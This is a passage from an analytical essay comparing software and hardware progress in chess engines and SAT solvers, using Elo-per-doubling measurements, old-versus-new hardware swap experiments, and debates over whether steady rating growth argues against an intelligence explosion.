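Here W₂ is the number of pairs the first engine won 2–0 and W₁ the number it won 1½–½, while L₂ and L₁ are the numbers it lost by those scores. The measure ignores pairs that ended 1–1. On this measure Stockfish 17 led by 221 points from the unbalanced openings and 205 from the ordinary ones, so nearly all of the difference between the two sets of openings disappeared. In games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, the leads were further apart, at 185 points from the unbalanced openings and 155 from the ordinary ones.

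Kaufman describes an older alternative called WILO, for wins and losses, in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*. It leaves out draws and has the advantage that rating gains do not shrink in longer games.

These measures are useful for telling engines apart, but their points are not interchangeable with Elo points. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reported 500 games between a development version of Stockfish and Stockfish 15. The development version led by 131 points in standard Elo and by 307 in a game-pair Elo, which treats each pair of games as a single game. The wiki's formula gives a lead of 157 for the same games. At 70 points per doubling, these leads would equal about 4-fold, 21-fold and 5-fold increases in computing power, respectively. Elo per doubling has to be measured on the same scale as the gain, and the folklore figure is for standard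 Elo.

### Is there a ceiling?

If each doubling adds fewer points, the ratings may approach a limit. Laskos fitted a curve to his 13 Houdini results and added up the gains from all further doublings. He got 4,810 for a perfect engine on the CCRL scale, or 1,640 points above Houdini 3. Without the last match, the same method had given 4,870. Another forum member summed the simpler formula, 18,100/(ln N)², and got about 4,540 or 4,590, depending on where the sum started. Laskos replied that this formula was not accurate enough at very high node counts for such a sum. Both curves fit the measured range well, so the gap of more than 200 points comes almost entirely from the extrapolation.

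A later experiment suggested a much lower limit. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller ran 3,000-game matches between two copies of the engine Komodo 9.3, giving one twice as much thinking time as the other. Over eight doublings, the gain from each fell from 144 rating points to 51. In the thread about the experiment, *Doubling of time control*, Laskos estimated that further doublings would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800.

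By November 2020 Stockfish 12 was already at about 3,700 on the CCRL's blitz list, and Laskos withdrew both his ceilings and his general statements about Elo per doubling. He now thought such figures made sense only for specified openings, opponents and ways of treating draws. He also pointed out that a perfect engine might not have the highest rating. A program that looked up the correct result of every position would never lose from a drawn position, but it might not set traps, so an imperfect engine could beat weaker opponents more often.

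Kominek sees a rating limit near 4,000 when he uses Chess324, a set of Fischer random starting positions with shuffled back-rank pieces. He thinks 4,500 may be reasonable with Pohl's unbalanced openings, and that the limit is below 4,000 on the CCRL's slower list because that list uses balanced openings. He thinks ratings are limited because chess games are short. Once two engines make only about one mistake per thousand moves, most of their games contain no mistake that matters. If games lasted a million moves, many more rating classes could exist above today's engines.

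Chess performance must have an upper bound in principle, because the game is finite and no engine can improve on perfect play, but Grace's later page on chess says "[we] know of no particular upper bound to chess performance". The rating at which progress appears to stop depends on the test, which is why Kominek's three figures differ by more than 500 points. Near any such ceiling, a large saving in compute may produce almost no rating gain, so a forecaster who converts points to compute at a fixed rate will conclude that software progress has nearly stopped.

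### Self-play inflates the gain

Draws usually make software progress look too small, while games between versions of the same engine make it look too large. The Stockfish team's own tests measured a gain of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, but the gain is 379 on the CCRL, where the versions play many different engines. At 70 points per doubling of compute, the team's figure converts to a gain of more than 500-fold, and the CCRL figure to 43-fold. hippke concluded that self-testing inflates scores, and directly measured the compute gap between the two versions at 32-fold.

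A plausible reason is that two versions of one engine evaluate most positions the same way. The newer version detects nearly everything the older one does and a little more, so its improvements decide a large share of the games. Results against other engines also depend on strengths and weaknesses that the new version did not change.

However, some of the gap between 631 and 379 may come from other differences between the tests. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tests the same versions of Stockfish at several speeds. Between version 8 and version 18, the engine gained 521 points in games of eight seconds plus 0.08 per move, but only 348 in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6, a third less with only the thinking time changed. Longer games don't always reduce the gain. The Stockfish wiki reports matches of 40,000 games between successive versions, and from version 7 to version 10 the gains added up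 to 225 points in short games and 235 in games six times as long.

The rating lists differ for similar reasons. In *Real engine ELO* (2026), a forum member noted that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on the CCRL's blitz list and 3,600 on its slower one. Kominek answered that neither list was wrong, because faster games are more sensitive to differences between engines. If a forecaster took an old rating from the slower list and a new one from the blitz list, the extra 200 points would look like a sevenfold gain in software.

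Self-play can inflate rating differences, which biases the conversion if only one of its two figures comes from self-play. Dividing a self-play rating gain by an Elo per doubling measured in a mixed pool of engines overstates software progress. The ladders for Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 also use self-play, with the engine facing a slower copy of itself, so their Elo per doubling may be inflated too. Dividing a CCRL gain by a figure from one of these ladders would then understate software progress. Using self-play for both figures should cancel some of the inflation, but a change in code and a change in speed may not inflate ratings equally.

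Adding up the steps of a ladder also assumes that the rating gaps are additive. Blass suspected that a direct match between an engine with n nodes and one with 4n would give a smaller gap than the two steps added together. Laskos thought the gap might be slightly larger, and expected very little distortion as long as each step was small. Very large steps are no use, because when an engine loses every game, the results don't show how much weaker it is.

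### Compute at a fixed strength

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by measuring the compute-equivalent gain directly, giving the weaker engine more time until the match is level. Evenly matched engines have a rating gap of zero on any scale, so the result does not depend on how the scale counts draws. The Stockfish wiki calls the resulting ratio of thinking times the equivalent time odds. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and about 16 times as much when Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

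The raw results can also be used to calculate what the conversion would have given. Stockfish 14 played matches with equal time and with up to eight times as much time as its opponent. Averaging its rating gain over those three doublings gives the Elo points gained per doubling of time for each set of conditions.

| Time for Stockfish 17 | Openings | Lead of Stockfish 17 at equal time | Elo per doubling for Stockfish 14 | Converted compute factor |
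|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 | Unbalanced | 165 | 61 | 7 |
| 10 seconds + 0.1 | Ordinary | 108 | 41 | 6 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 | Unbalanced | 164 | 39 | 18 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 | Ordinary | 72 | 21 | 10 |

Elo per doubling for one engine ranges from 21 to 61 in this table, but the converted factors are fairly close to the direct ones because both numbers in each row come from the same conditions. Mixing rows gives far worse answers. In the longer games, combining the lead from unbalanced openings with the Elo per doubling from ordinary ones gives a factor of about 200, while the opposite combination gives 3.5. This seems to me the strongest argument against taking the two numbers from different sources, as anyone who applies the folklore figure to a rating list has to do.

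The factor rises from 6 in short games to 16 with longer thinking time, so the newer software is worth a larger multiple of compute when more compute is available, as in the alpha–beta pruning example. The speed-up of at least six times claimed in the Stockfish 17 release notes matches the figure for short games. The figure of 16 is less certain because Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times the thinking time, so reaching 16 requires extending the curve by another doubling.

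The conversion also depends on what counts as compute. Time on a fixed machine is a safer measure than nodes searched when comparing versions, because the work per node has changed by a factor of about two over Stockfish's history, according to Kominek. Adding processors is also not equivalent to adding time. In an older test on the Stockfish wiki, multiplying the thinking time by eight added 218 rating points, while increasing the processor threads from one to eight added 179.

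Search depth is a worse measure than either. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 from the starting position, and about 21 times as many to reach depth 30. But newer versions prune more of the tree, so Stockfish 17 reaches depth 49 without examining many moves that Stockfish 10 would have examined. Some of the reduction in nodes therefore comes from a less thorough search, and only a match can show how much that weakens its play.

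## Running new engines on old computers and old engines on new ones

Old chess engines still run, so researchers can compare hardware and software more directly than with Grace's subtraction, by running new engines on old computers and old engines on new ones. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that where computers are visibly getting better at something, people are usually better off with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. Without giving match results, he called this "definitely true in computer chess", although chess programmers put in far less work than Intel puts into its chips.

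If ten years of software work cuts the compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of 30, and ten years of chip-making makes computers 10 times faster, the new engine on the old computer beats the old engine on the new one. But the saving from software can depend on how much compute the engines have, so a test on one pair of computers may not show whether software or hardware improved more.

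### Christiano's two matches

Paul Christiano designed his 2021 proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, around this difficulty. He divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A pruning rule that helps only in deep searches is an example of adaptation, because it would have been of little use on a 1995 computer.

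He proposed two matches to separate adaptation from the rest:

- The old engine plays on the hardware of its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until the match is level. This measures how much better the new software is at the job the old engine was built for.
- The new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until the match is level. This measures the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger computers.

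Christiano gave a hypothetical example. The new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. Software progress would be a factor of 100 by the first test and 10,000 by the second, and most estimates would fall in between, depending on the hardware used.

He cared about the difference because he wanted to predict what a massive increase in software research would achieve. If computers stopped getting more powerful, researchers could still find better software, but they would have no bigger machines to adapt it to. The first match is therefore the better guide to that case, though it probably gives too low a figure because few people still try to make engines play well on tiny computers.

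Christiano also asked for controls. The new engine should get no more memory than the old machine had. Testers should remove opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them took more computing than the old engine's programmers could have obtained. Otherwise, testers would credit human research with gains that came from computers.

### New software on old computers

hippke had already run something close to the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, hippke played about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and a series of older engines. Limiting the number of nodes stood in for slower machines, and old benchmarks linked node counts to processor speeds and then to years. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of 2,850, at about 68 million instructions per second. A 486 processor running at 100 MHz, on sale in 1994, could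 manage 70 million.

With software from 2016, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, meaning that the computers are already good enough for much stronger performance and only the software is missing. hippke put the overhang in chess at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. It was smaller on the slowest machines, and hippke doubted that future engines would ever increase it beyond a factor of 1,000.

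*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke's 2021 rerun, replaced the general processor ratings with speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish on old PCs. With these speeds, Stockfish needed hardware from 1997, rather than 1994, to play at Kasparov's level. The PC engines of the day reached that level only in about 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

The date depends heavily on how much time the engine gets per move. The rerun's baseline games allowed 22.5 seconds a move, while a classical tournament game allows about three minutes. The table combines the measured speeds with hippke's ratings for Stockfish 8 at different node counts, and we interpolated between those ratings ourselves.

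| Computer | Nodes per second | Nodes in 22.5 seconds | Rating | Nodes in 3 minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 22,500 | 2,550 | 180,000 | 3,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 140,000 | 2,980 | 1.1 million | 3,210 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 2.9 million | 3,250 | 23 million | over 3,300 |

A new engine plays well above Kasparov's level on a 1995 Pentium at 22.5 seconds a move, and on a 1989 386 at three minutes a move. Three minutes is the fairer basis for comparison with the PC engines of 2006, because the SSDF tests its engines at tournament speed. The overhang would then be about 17 years instead of ten.

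The date of 1997 is hard to derive from these numbers. A good PC in 1997 searched between about 28,000 and 85,000 nodes a second, depending on which of hippke's speeds one interpolates between. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes a move to play at 2,850, so it would have needed one to three seconds a move on such a PC. hippke warned that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few for the 1990s. CCRL ratings are also not directly comparable with Kasparov's human rating. A modern engine on a mid-1990s PC would very probably have been stronger than any engine people ran on one at the time, but the overhang could easily be several years longer or shorter than ten.

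Another error comes from memory, which hippke did not reduce to historical levels. hippke thought that the size of the table in which Stockfish stores positions it has already searched was worth only a few rating points. An error in the opposite direction comes from the processors. People had to recompile the engine to run it on very old ones at all, and hippke guessed that tuning it properly for them would make it a few times faster.

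Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reprints a more recent test by a player called EvilNalu, who ran the neural-network engine Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero. This computer has roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. Stockfish searched only 2,200 nodes a second on it, but decisively beat Fritz Bahrain running on a fast desktop. Fritz Bahrain had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

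To get a close match, EvilNalu slowed the Pi down, gave it a thirtieth of the opponent's time and replaced Fritz with Stockfish 1.0, which was about 50 points stronger and easier to automate. At the equivalent of 50 nodes a second, Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100, for a rating of about 2,750. At 100 nodes a second, it scored 59.5, for a rating of about 2,900.

At classical speed this comes to perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 nodes a move for Kasparov's level, a sixth to an eighth of what Stockfish 8 needed. But each node now takes more computation, and Stockfish 17.1 searches only about 35% as many per second as Stockfish 6 did on EvilNalu's computers. If Stockfish 8 was about as fast as Stockfish 6, nine years of work cut the compute needed for this level of play by only a factor of two or three, which fits hippke's suspicion that software for very slow machines was running into diminishing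 returns. A real machine of that speed also could not have run Stockfish 17.1, because the network would not have fitted in its memory.

### Old software on new computers

The second of Christiano's matches turned out to be harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke chose Rebel 6 because its author had adapted it to the interface that modern testing programs use. It came from a series of engines that had been among the strongest since the 1980s. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish 14 at equal speed.

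A result like this only gives a lower bound on the gap. If Rebel drew three games in every thousand, it would have about a 5% chance of drawing none, and by the Elo formula that draw rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 points. The games were also very fast, at about two seconds a move, so the old engine could use little of the extra computing that a modern machine could have given it in a tournament game.

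hippke then tried two engines that were closer together, Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. This was the test that put the compute gap between them at 32-fold, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. Over the eight years from 2013 to 2021, the speed of a good processor costing under $1,000 had risen from 10 million to 78 million nodes a second, or about eightfold. On these figures Yudkowsky was right. The new engine on the old machine would beat the old engine on the new one, because the old engine would have only a quarter of the extra compute it needed.

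hippke summed up the experiment differently, and concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is 50% of their 379-point gap on the CCRL list and 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests. But the versions played on equal hardware in both cases, so the 379 or 631 points are the contribution of software alone, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to them. Total progress is then 568 or 820 points, and hardware's share drops to 33% or 23%.

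Counting doublings of effective compute avoids the choice between rating lists. Hardware contributed three doublings and software five, so hardware supplied three eighths of the growth. Even that share may be too high, because the newer processor owes much of its speed to extra cores, which help an engine less than an equal increase in the speed of one core. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less. hippke expected longer games to give similar results, but later versions of Stockfish have saved more compute in longer games.

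An earlier estimate by hippke, in the comments on Christiano's proposal, still circulates as a 70:30 split in favour of software. Hippke compared 700 points from software over eight years with 375 points from a 400-fold increase in compute, at 70 points per doubling. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would be worth about 605 points at that rate. The 400-fold figure is also far larger than the eightfold increase hippke later measured, so the estimate is unreliable.

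Other people have tried the swap with engines from different programmers. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) responds to two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, who insisted that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers got faster. Silver ran Komodo 8 on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core desktop processor. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 levels deep on the phone as on the desktop, but it won 5–1 without losing a game. Silver stopped at six games because he had to enter every move by hand, and he was writing for ChessBase, which sold Komodo. Still, six games are enough to refute the claim that all the progress came from hardware.

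A much stronger test appears in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost and others, 2020). Roman Zhukov matched a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before it had a neural network, with Fruit 2.1 from 2005. Both ran on one core of the same processor, but Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds a move, while Stockfish had 8 seconds plus 0.04 seconds a move. In 100 games Stockfish won 52, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo points. It searched 187,000 nodes a move, compared with Fruit's 275 million. At three minutes a move, Stockfish's total would be about 1,000 nodes a second, not far above the 700 that Zhukov gives for the program Chess 4 on a large mainframe in 1975.

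| Newer engine | Older engine | Newer engine's handicap | Result for the newer engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 8 (2014) | Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | 50 times slower | Won 5–1 |
| Stockfish 13 (2021) | Stockfish 3 (2013) | 32 times less compute | Level |
| Stockfish, April 2020 | Fruit 2.1 (2005) | 1,000 times less time | Won 70.5–29.5 |

A factor of 32 in eight years is one doubling every 19 months. The other two matches give only a minimum, because the newer engine won despite its handicap, but both imply at least one doubling every 17 or 18 months. For engines since about 2005, three quite different tests are therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's view. They don't show that the same was true in the 1980s and 1990s, when hardware was improving faster and engines had far less computing power.

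### The same history with opposite answers

Christiano eventually got a comparison with the program that had first interested him. In December 2021 he posted hippke's graphs in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay attacking AI forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. The graphs compared Fritz, the 1995 champion, with Stockfish 8. Christiano had avoided later versions with neural networks so as not to confuse the computing spent on developing an engine with the computing it uses to play.

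Christiano estimated that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 title while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent far more than 1,000 times less. The software gain is 5.6 doublings, and the hardware gain is well over 10. He concluded that software progress had been several times less important than hardware progress by this measure, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

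But he added that software looks far more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because nobody can realistically scale the old program up to that level, however much hardware they buy.

Running a new engine on old computers and an old engine on new ones can give very different estimates of software progress, because adding compute raises an engine's rating steeply when it has little compute and only slightly when it has a lot. Suppose the new engine is 1,000 points stronger than the old one on any given machine. To bring the new engine down to the old one's 1995 level, a tester has to reduce its compute to a range where each halving might lower its rating by 200 points. Five halvings are enough, so the new software appears equivalent to 32 times as much compute. To bring the old engine up to the new one's 2015 level, the tester has to add compute in a range where each doubling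 might gain only 20 points. That takes 50 doublings, or about a quadrillion times as much compute.

One commenter put the same idea into a formula. Ignoring all the constants, let the rating be

R = log(log C) + t

where C is compute and t is time, which stands for steady improvement in software. If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C is simply t, and the rating grows at the rate

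dR/dt = 1/t + 1

The 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more until t = 1 and software contributes more afterwards, although neither has changed its rate of growth. The commenter offered this as a guess about the general pattern and didn't fit it to data. If it is roughly right, no single split can describe the whole history of computer chess. An average over four decades, such as Grace's even split, would mix an early period in which hardware mattered more with a later one in which software did.

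Another comment had cited the poor performance of new algorithms on old hardware as support for Christiano's view that much software work is adaptation to bigger machines. Yudkowsky replied that modern Stockfish beats historical engines on equal resources as far back as computers have enough memory to load it. The experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that the newer engine wins, but they also support Christiano's view, because newer engines save less computation on slower machines. The saving was 50-fold for 21 years of progress measured on 1995 hardware, and more than 1,000-fold for 15 years of progress when Zhukov's Fruit had the full thinking time of a tournament game on a far faster machine.

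Christiano preferred the smaller number for predicting how fast AI might take off. If a chess project in 1995 had obtained 20 more years of chess software, he wrote, it could have matched the leader with 50 times less compute. That is a large advantage, but a rival with 50 times the budget could have cancelled it. He noted that a comparison with Deep Blue would give a much more extreme ratio. Nobody tuned Stockfish 8 for 1995 machines, as a real project at the time presumably would have done with the new ideas, so 50 is probably too low.

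### The same swap with SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three new Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and three old ones on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
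| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. The two teams tie at 124 if one counts every problem that at least one member of a team solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. This result is much more favorable to software than Grace's reading of the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011.

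The table also shows a clear case of a solver adapted to newer hardware. MapleSat19, which won the field's 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern machines. At the other extreme, Grasp gained almost nothing from 20 years of hardware progress.

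Changing both hardware and software added far more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. The old solvers solved an average of 53 of the 200 problems on the old computer. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, for a total of 68, but changing both added 138. About half of the progress therefore can't be assigned to either one. Part of that half may just reflect how many of the problems happened to be of middling difficulty, since the number of problems solved, like Elo points, doesn't measure compute.

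Fichte and colleagues needed problems that were not too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones, and they passed over recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer. They also decided against an open rematch, because developers would optimise modern solvers for old hardware. That would spoil a historical comparison, though it is close to what Christiano wanted, which was an engine that somebody had tried to make good on a tiny computer.

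Armin Biere, who wrote the SAT solver CaDiCaL, has since measured software progress separately by running 25 competition-winning solvers from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware, with problems from seven different years (Biere 2023). He was responding to colleagues who saw no breakthrough in the past two decades, and he found that solvers were still getting faster.

### Why software might keep pace with hardware

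Robin Hanson thought the similar rates of hardware and algorithmic progress in Grace's draft were an odd coincidence, because large companies with big research budgets make chips, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy one another. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* he considered four causes that might affect both. He favoured the explanation that faster hardware lets researchers try out more ideas for algorithms, and had doubts about the other three. Digital technologies might all improve quickly, but many don't. Better programming tools might help both fields, but experts in neither gave them much credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible, but that was not the explanation he had heard. He later added a variant of his favoured explanation, in which people already know better algorithms but have to wait for computers large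 enough to make them worthwhile.

The coincidence between software and hardware gains is weaker than it looked in 2013. In the fields Grace studied, software gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 times the hardware gains. In chess, software has improved more than hardware since 2005. A programmer who posts as syzygy estimated in *The future of computer chess* that the speed of a single processor core rose less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020, while Zhukov's match implies a software gain of more than 1,000-fold over the same years.

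Some chess programmers vocally support Hanson's variant about waiting for larger computers. In the same 2025 discussion, Christopher Whittington argued that people were confusing algorithmic progress with software that large memories and high speeds had made possible. Stockfish, for example, gathers a good deal of information about a position in the first few milliseconds of its search and uses it to guide the rest. This technique would be useless on a machine that examines a few hundred positions a second. He accepted that some progress had been purely algorithmic, but said that "mostly it came as a result of hardware allowing it".

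Zhukov's match is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. Stockfish had 8 megabytes for its table of searched positions, compared with Fruit's 256, and searched about a thousandth as many nodes. With those limits, it would have run easily on a PC from 2005 (syzygy's had two gigabytes of memory) and beaten every engine of that year.

Whittington has a better case on older computers. Thorsten Czub proposed testing modern ideas on the Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer of the early 1990s with a 5 MHz processor, 8 kilobytes of working memory and a rating of 1,950 on the SSDF list. Uri Blass, another contributor, guessed that current knowledge would add at least 200 points on the same hardware, but thought nobody would do the work unpaid. A 200-point gain would be small compared with the thousand or more points that separate modern engines from 1990s engines on modern machines.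 Some participants pointed to recent engines that fit into 4 or 64 kilobytes, but those limits apply to the program file, not to the memory the engine uses while running.

Neural networks fit Hanson's variant best. In hippke's 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large network, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor, although such engines can overtake classical ones on modern hardware. Training compute is a separate problem for the swap. One reader of Christiano's proposal described the Go program KataGo, which reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while examining just one line of play per move. Older programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. A swap would attribute nearly all of this improvement to software, but the reader argued that the underlying algorithms were old and that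 new hardware had made the training practical.

Hanson's preferred explanation, that hardware helps by allowing more experiments, fits the recent history of chess better than the idea that better algorithms needed larger computers. A change to an engine usually raises its rating by only a few points, and detecting that gain takes thousands of games. According to hippke, Stockfish's developers therefore do most of their testing in games of about 30 seconds, and nobody tunes the engine for much less compute than that. syzygy also said that hardware had enabled progress in two ways, by making it possible to play many fast games and through the internet, where programmers could share code, including Fruit's.

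From this explanation, Hanson predicted that progress would continue in parallel algorithms but slow down in serial ones, because single processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate while parallel computing had not. The prediction about serial algorithms was wrong for chess, where Stockfish improved enormously even when restricted to one core. Hanson had assumed that researchers need fast serial machines to improve serial algorithms, but chess developers can run thousands of test games side by side on ordinary computers. They could therefore run more experiments every year even while each core was getting faster only slowly.

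Hanson also thought that if hardware was the key, self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains. How much less likely depends on which version of his explanation is right. If better algorithms need larger machines to run on, progress eventually stops when the stock of computers is fixed. If the computers are needed for experiments, the same stock can be used to keep testing new ideas, and progress slows only as good ideas get harder to find.

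## Does steady rating growth argue against an intelligence explosion?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Several writers have used computer chess as evidence against this idea. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computers got exponentially faster, and chess software got exponentially more efficient.
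2. Ratings nevertheless rose in roughly a straight line, by about 50 points a year.
3. Designing AI may be like playing chess, so that exponentially more intelligence brings only steady gains in design ability.
4. An AI that improves itself would then get better at a nearly steady rate, without an explosion.

The rating lists support the first two steps fairly well. The third is much harder to defend because no engine on those lists designed its successor.

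### Felten's equation

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the argument in a series of blog posts in January 2018. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he first rejected the idea that machine intelligence could grow faster than any exponential, since he knew of no theoretical basis for it. In his next post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), he turned to ordinary exponential growth. He showed a chart of chess ratings since the 1980s and called the result "remarkably linear".

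Suppose that a machine's ability to design other machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Its intelligence then grows at the rate

dI/dt = k log I

where k is a constant. After a long time T, I grows roughly like T log T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line. Going from T = 1,000 to T = 2,000 multiplies T log T by 2.2, while steady growth would multiply it by 2. If design ability were proportional to intelligence instead, the right-hand side would be kI and growth would be exponential.

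Felten did not claim to know which equation is right, but he found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" and thought that people who expect an explosion should have to explain why machine design would be different. His mathematics is correct, but the chess chart does not show that the equation applies, because it tracks how playing strength rose as computers and software improved, not how quickly a machine of a given intelligence can improve the next one.

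A much broader version of the argument, circulating online by 2010, held that each doubling of resources brings the same gain in capability, whether in chess programs, computer memory or rockets. Animal brains seemed to fit, because successive advances from worms with hundreds of neurons to vertebrates with billions required exponentially more neurons. Humans were the obvious exception, since our ancestors' brains only about tripled in size over five or six million years while their abilities changed enormously. The proposed explanation was that apes already had highly developed brains and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it had a huge effect. On this view, AI would not make a similar jump because engineers work on all of its abilities at once.

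### Chess, Go, weather and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso tested the relationship between computing power and performance in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
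|---|---|---|
| Chess, 31 programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go, 104 programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94%, depending on how far ahead |
| Protein folding, 5 models | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess figure is 73 points per doubling, close to the folklore figure of 70. The 88% includes much of what better software achieved, because software and computers improved over the same decades and the regression included only computing power. It therefore does not contradict Grace's even split, even though Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to things like algorithmic improvements that did not depend on computing power.

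Some of the straight lines also can't continue for long. A drilling success rate can't exceed 100%, and at 43 points per tenfold increase in computing power, it would go from zero to 100% in less than three such increases. The fitted line for BP exceeds 100% in places because Thompson and colleagues first removed a time trend to allow for the easy wells running out. The protein-folding score also has a maximum, and its line is fitted to only five models.

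In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad used these results to argue against an intelligence explosion. He concluded that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear improvements in intelligence-related tasks". He also noted that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expected many readers to find implausible.

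Thorstad expected opponents to object that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor measures of intelligence. He invited them to name better measures that show consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had yet offered a plausible one. His argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### Points or odds

Elo points measure odds on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 50 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33. A program that gains 50 points every year therefore doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every 2.4 years. Readers of Felten's post replied that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality.

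Felten discussed the choice of rating scale in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He exponentiated the Elo rating to define "ExpElo", in which the ratio of two players' ratings, rather than the difference, predicts the result. The two systems make identical predictions, but progress in chess looks linear in Elo and exponential in ExpElo. He noted that the same change would make any linearly growing measure look exponential. He kept Elo because it seemed the more natural measure of skill, pointing to the US Chess Federation's evenly spaced rating classes.

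Elo ratings are useful for sorting chess players, but they give no reason to think that a machine 200 points stronger would do a fixed amount more research. One reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that chess only shows which player is better, so any number attached to the gap is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that image recognition and many other tasks have a natural measure, the error rate.

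The error rate doesn't settle the matter either. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten supposed that an AI's error rate falls exponentially and that people use the AI only once it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Its practical value is zero for years, rises sharply when it overtakes people, and soon levels off because few errors are left to remove. Steady technical progress can therefore look like a straight line, an exponential or a sudden step within one series of posts, depending on the measure.

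Felten also expected chess ratings to flatten on any scale as engines approached perfect play. A player who errs on 1% of moves, in games of 50 moves, would play roughly half its games perfectly and at worst draw those against a perfect opponent. It would therefore score at least 25% and be rated no more than about 200 points lower. Using research by Ken Regan, Felten put the ceiling at around 3,600 and expected growth to last only a couple more years. Stockfish later passed that figure on the CCRL's blitz list, which may not use quite the same scale. If chess ratings have a ceiling, they could not have grown without limit even if engines had been designing each other.

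### From playing strength to research

Measuring progress in odds instead of rating points does not by itself answer the argument against an intelligence explosion, because even the odds grew more slowly than computing power. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year, which is exponential growth of 24% a year in odds, while their computing power grew by 38% a year.

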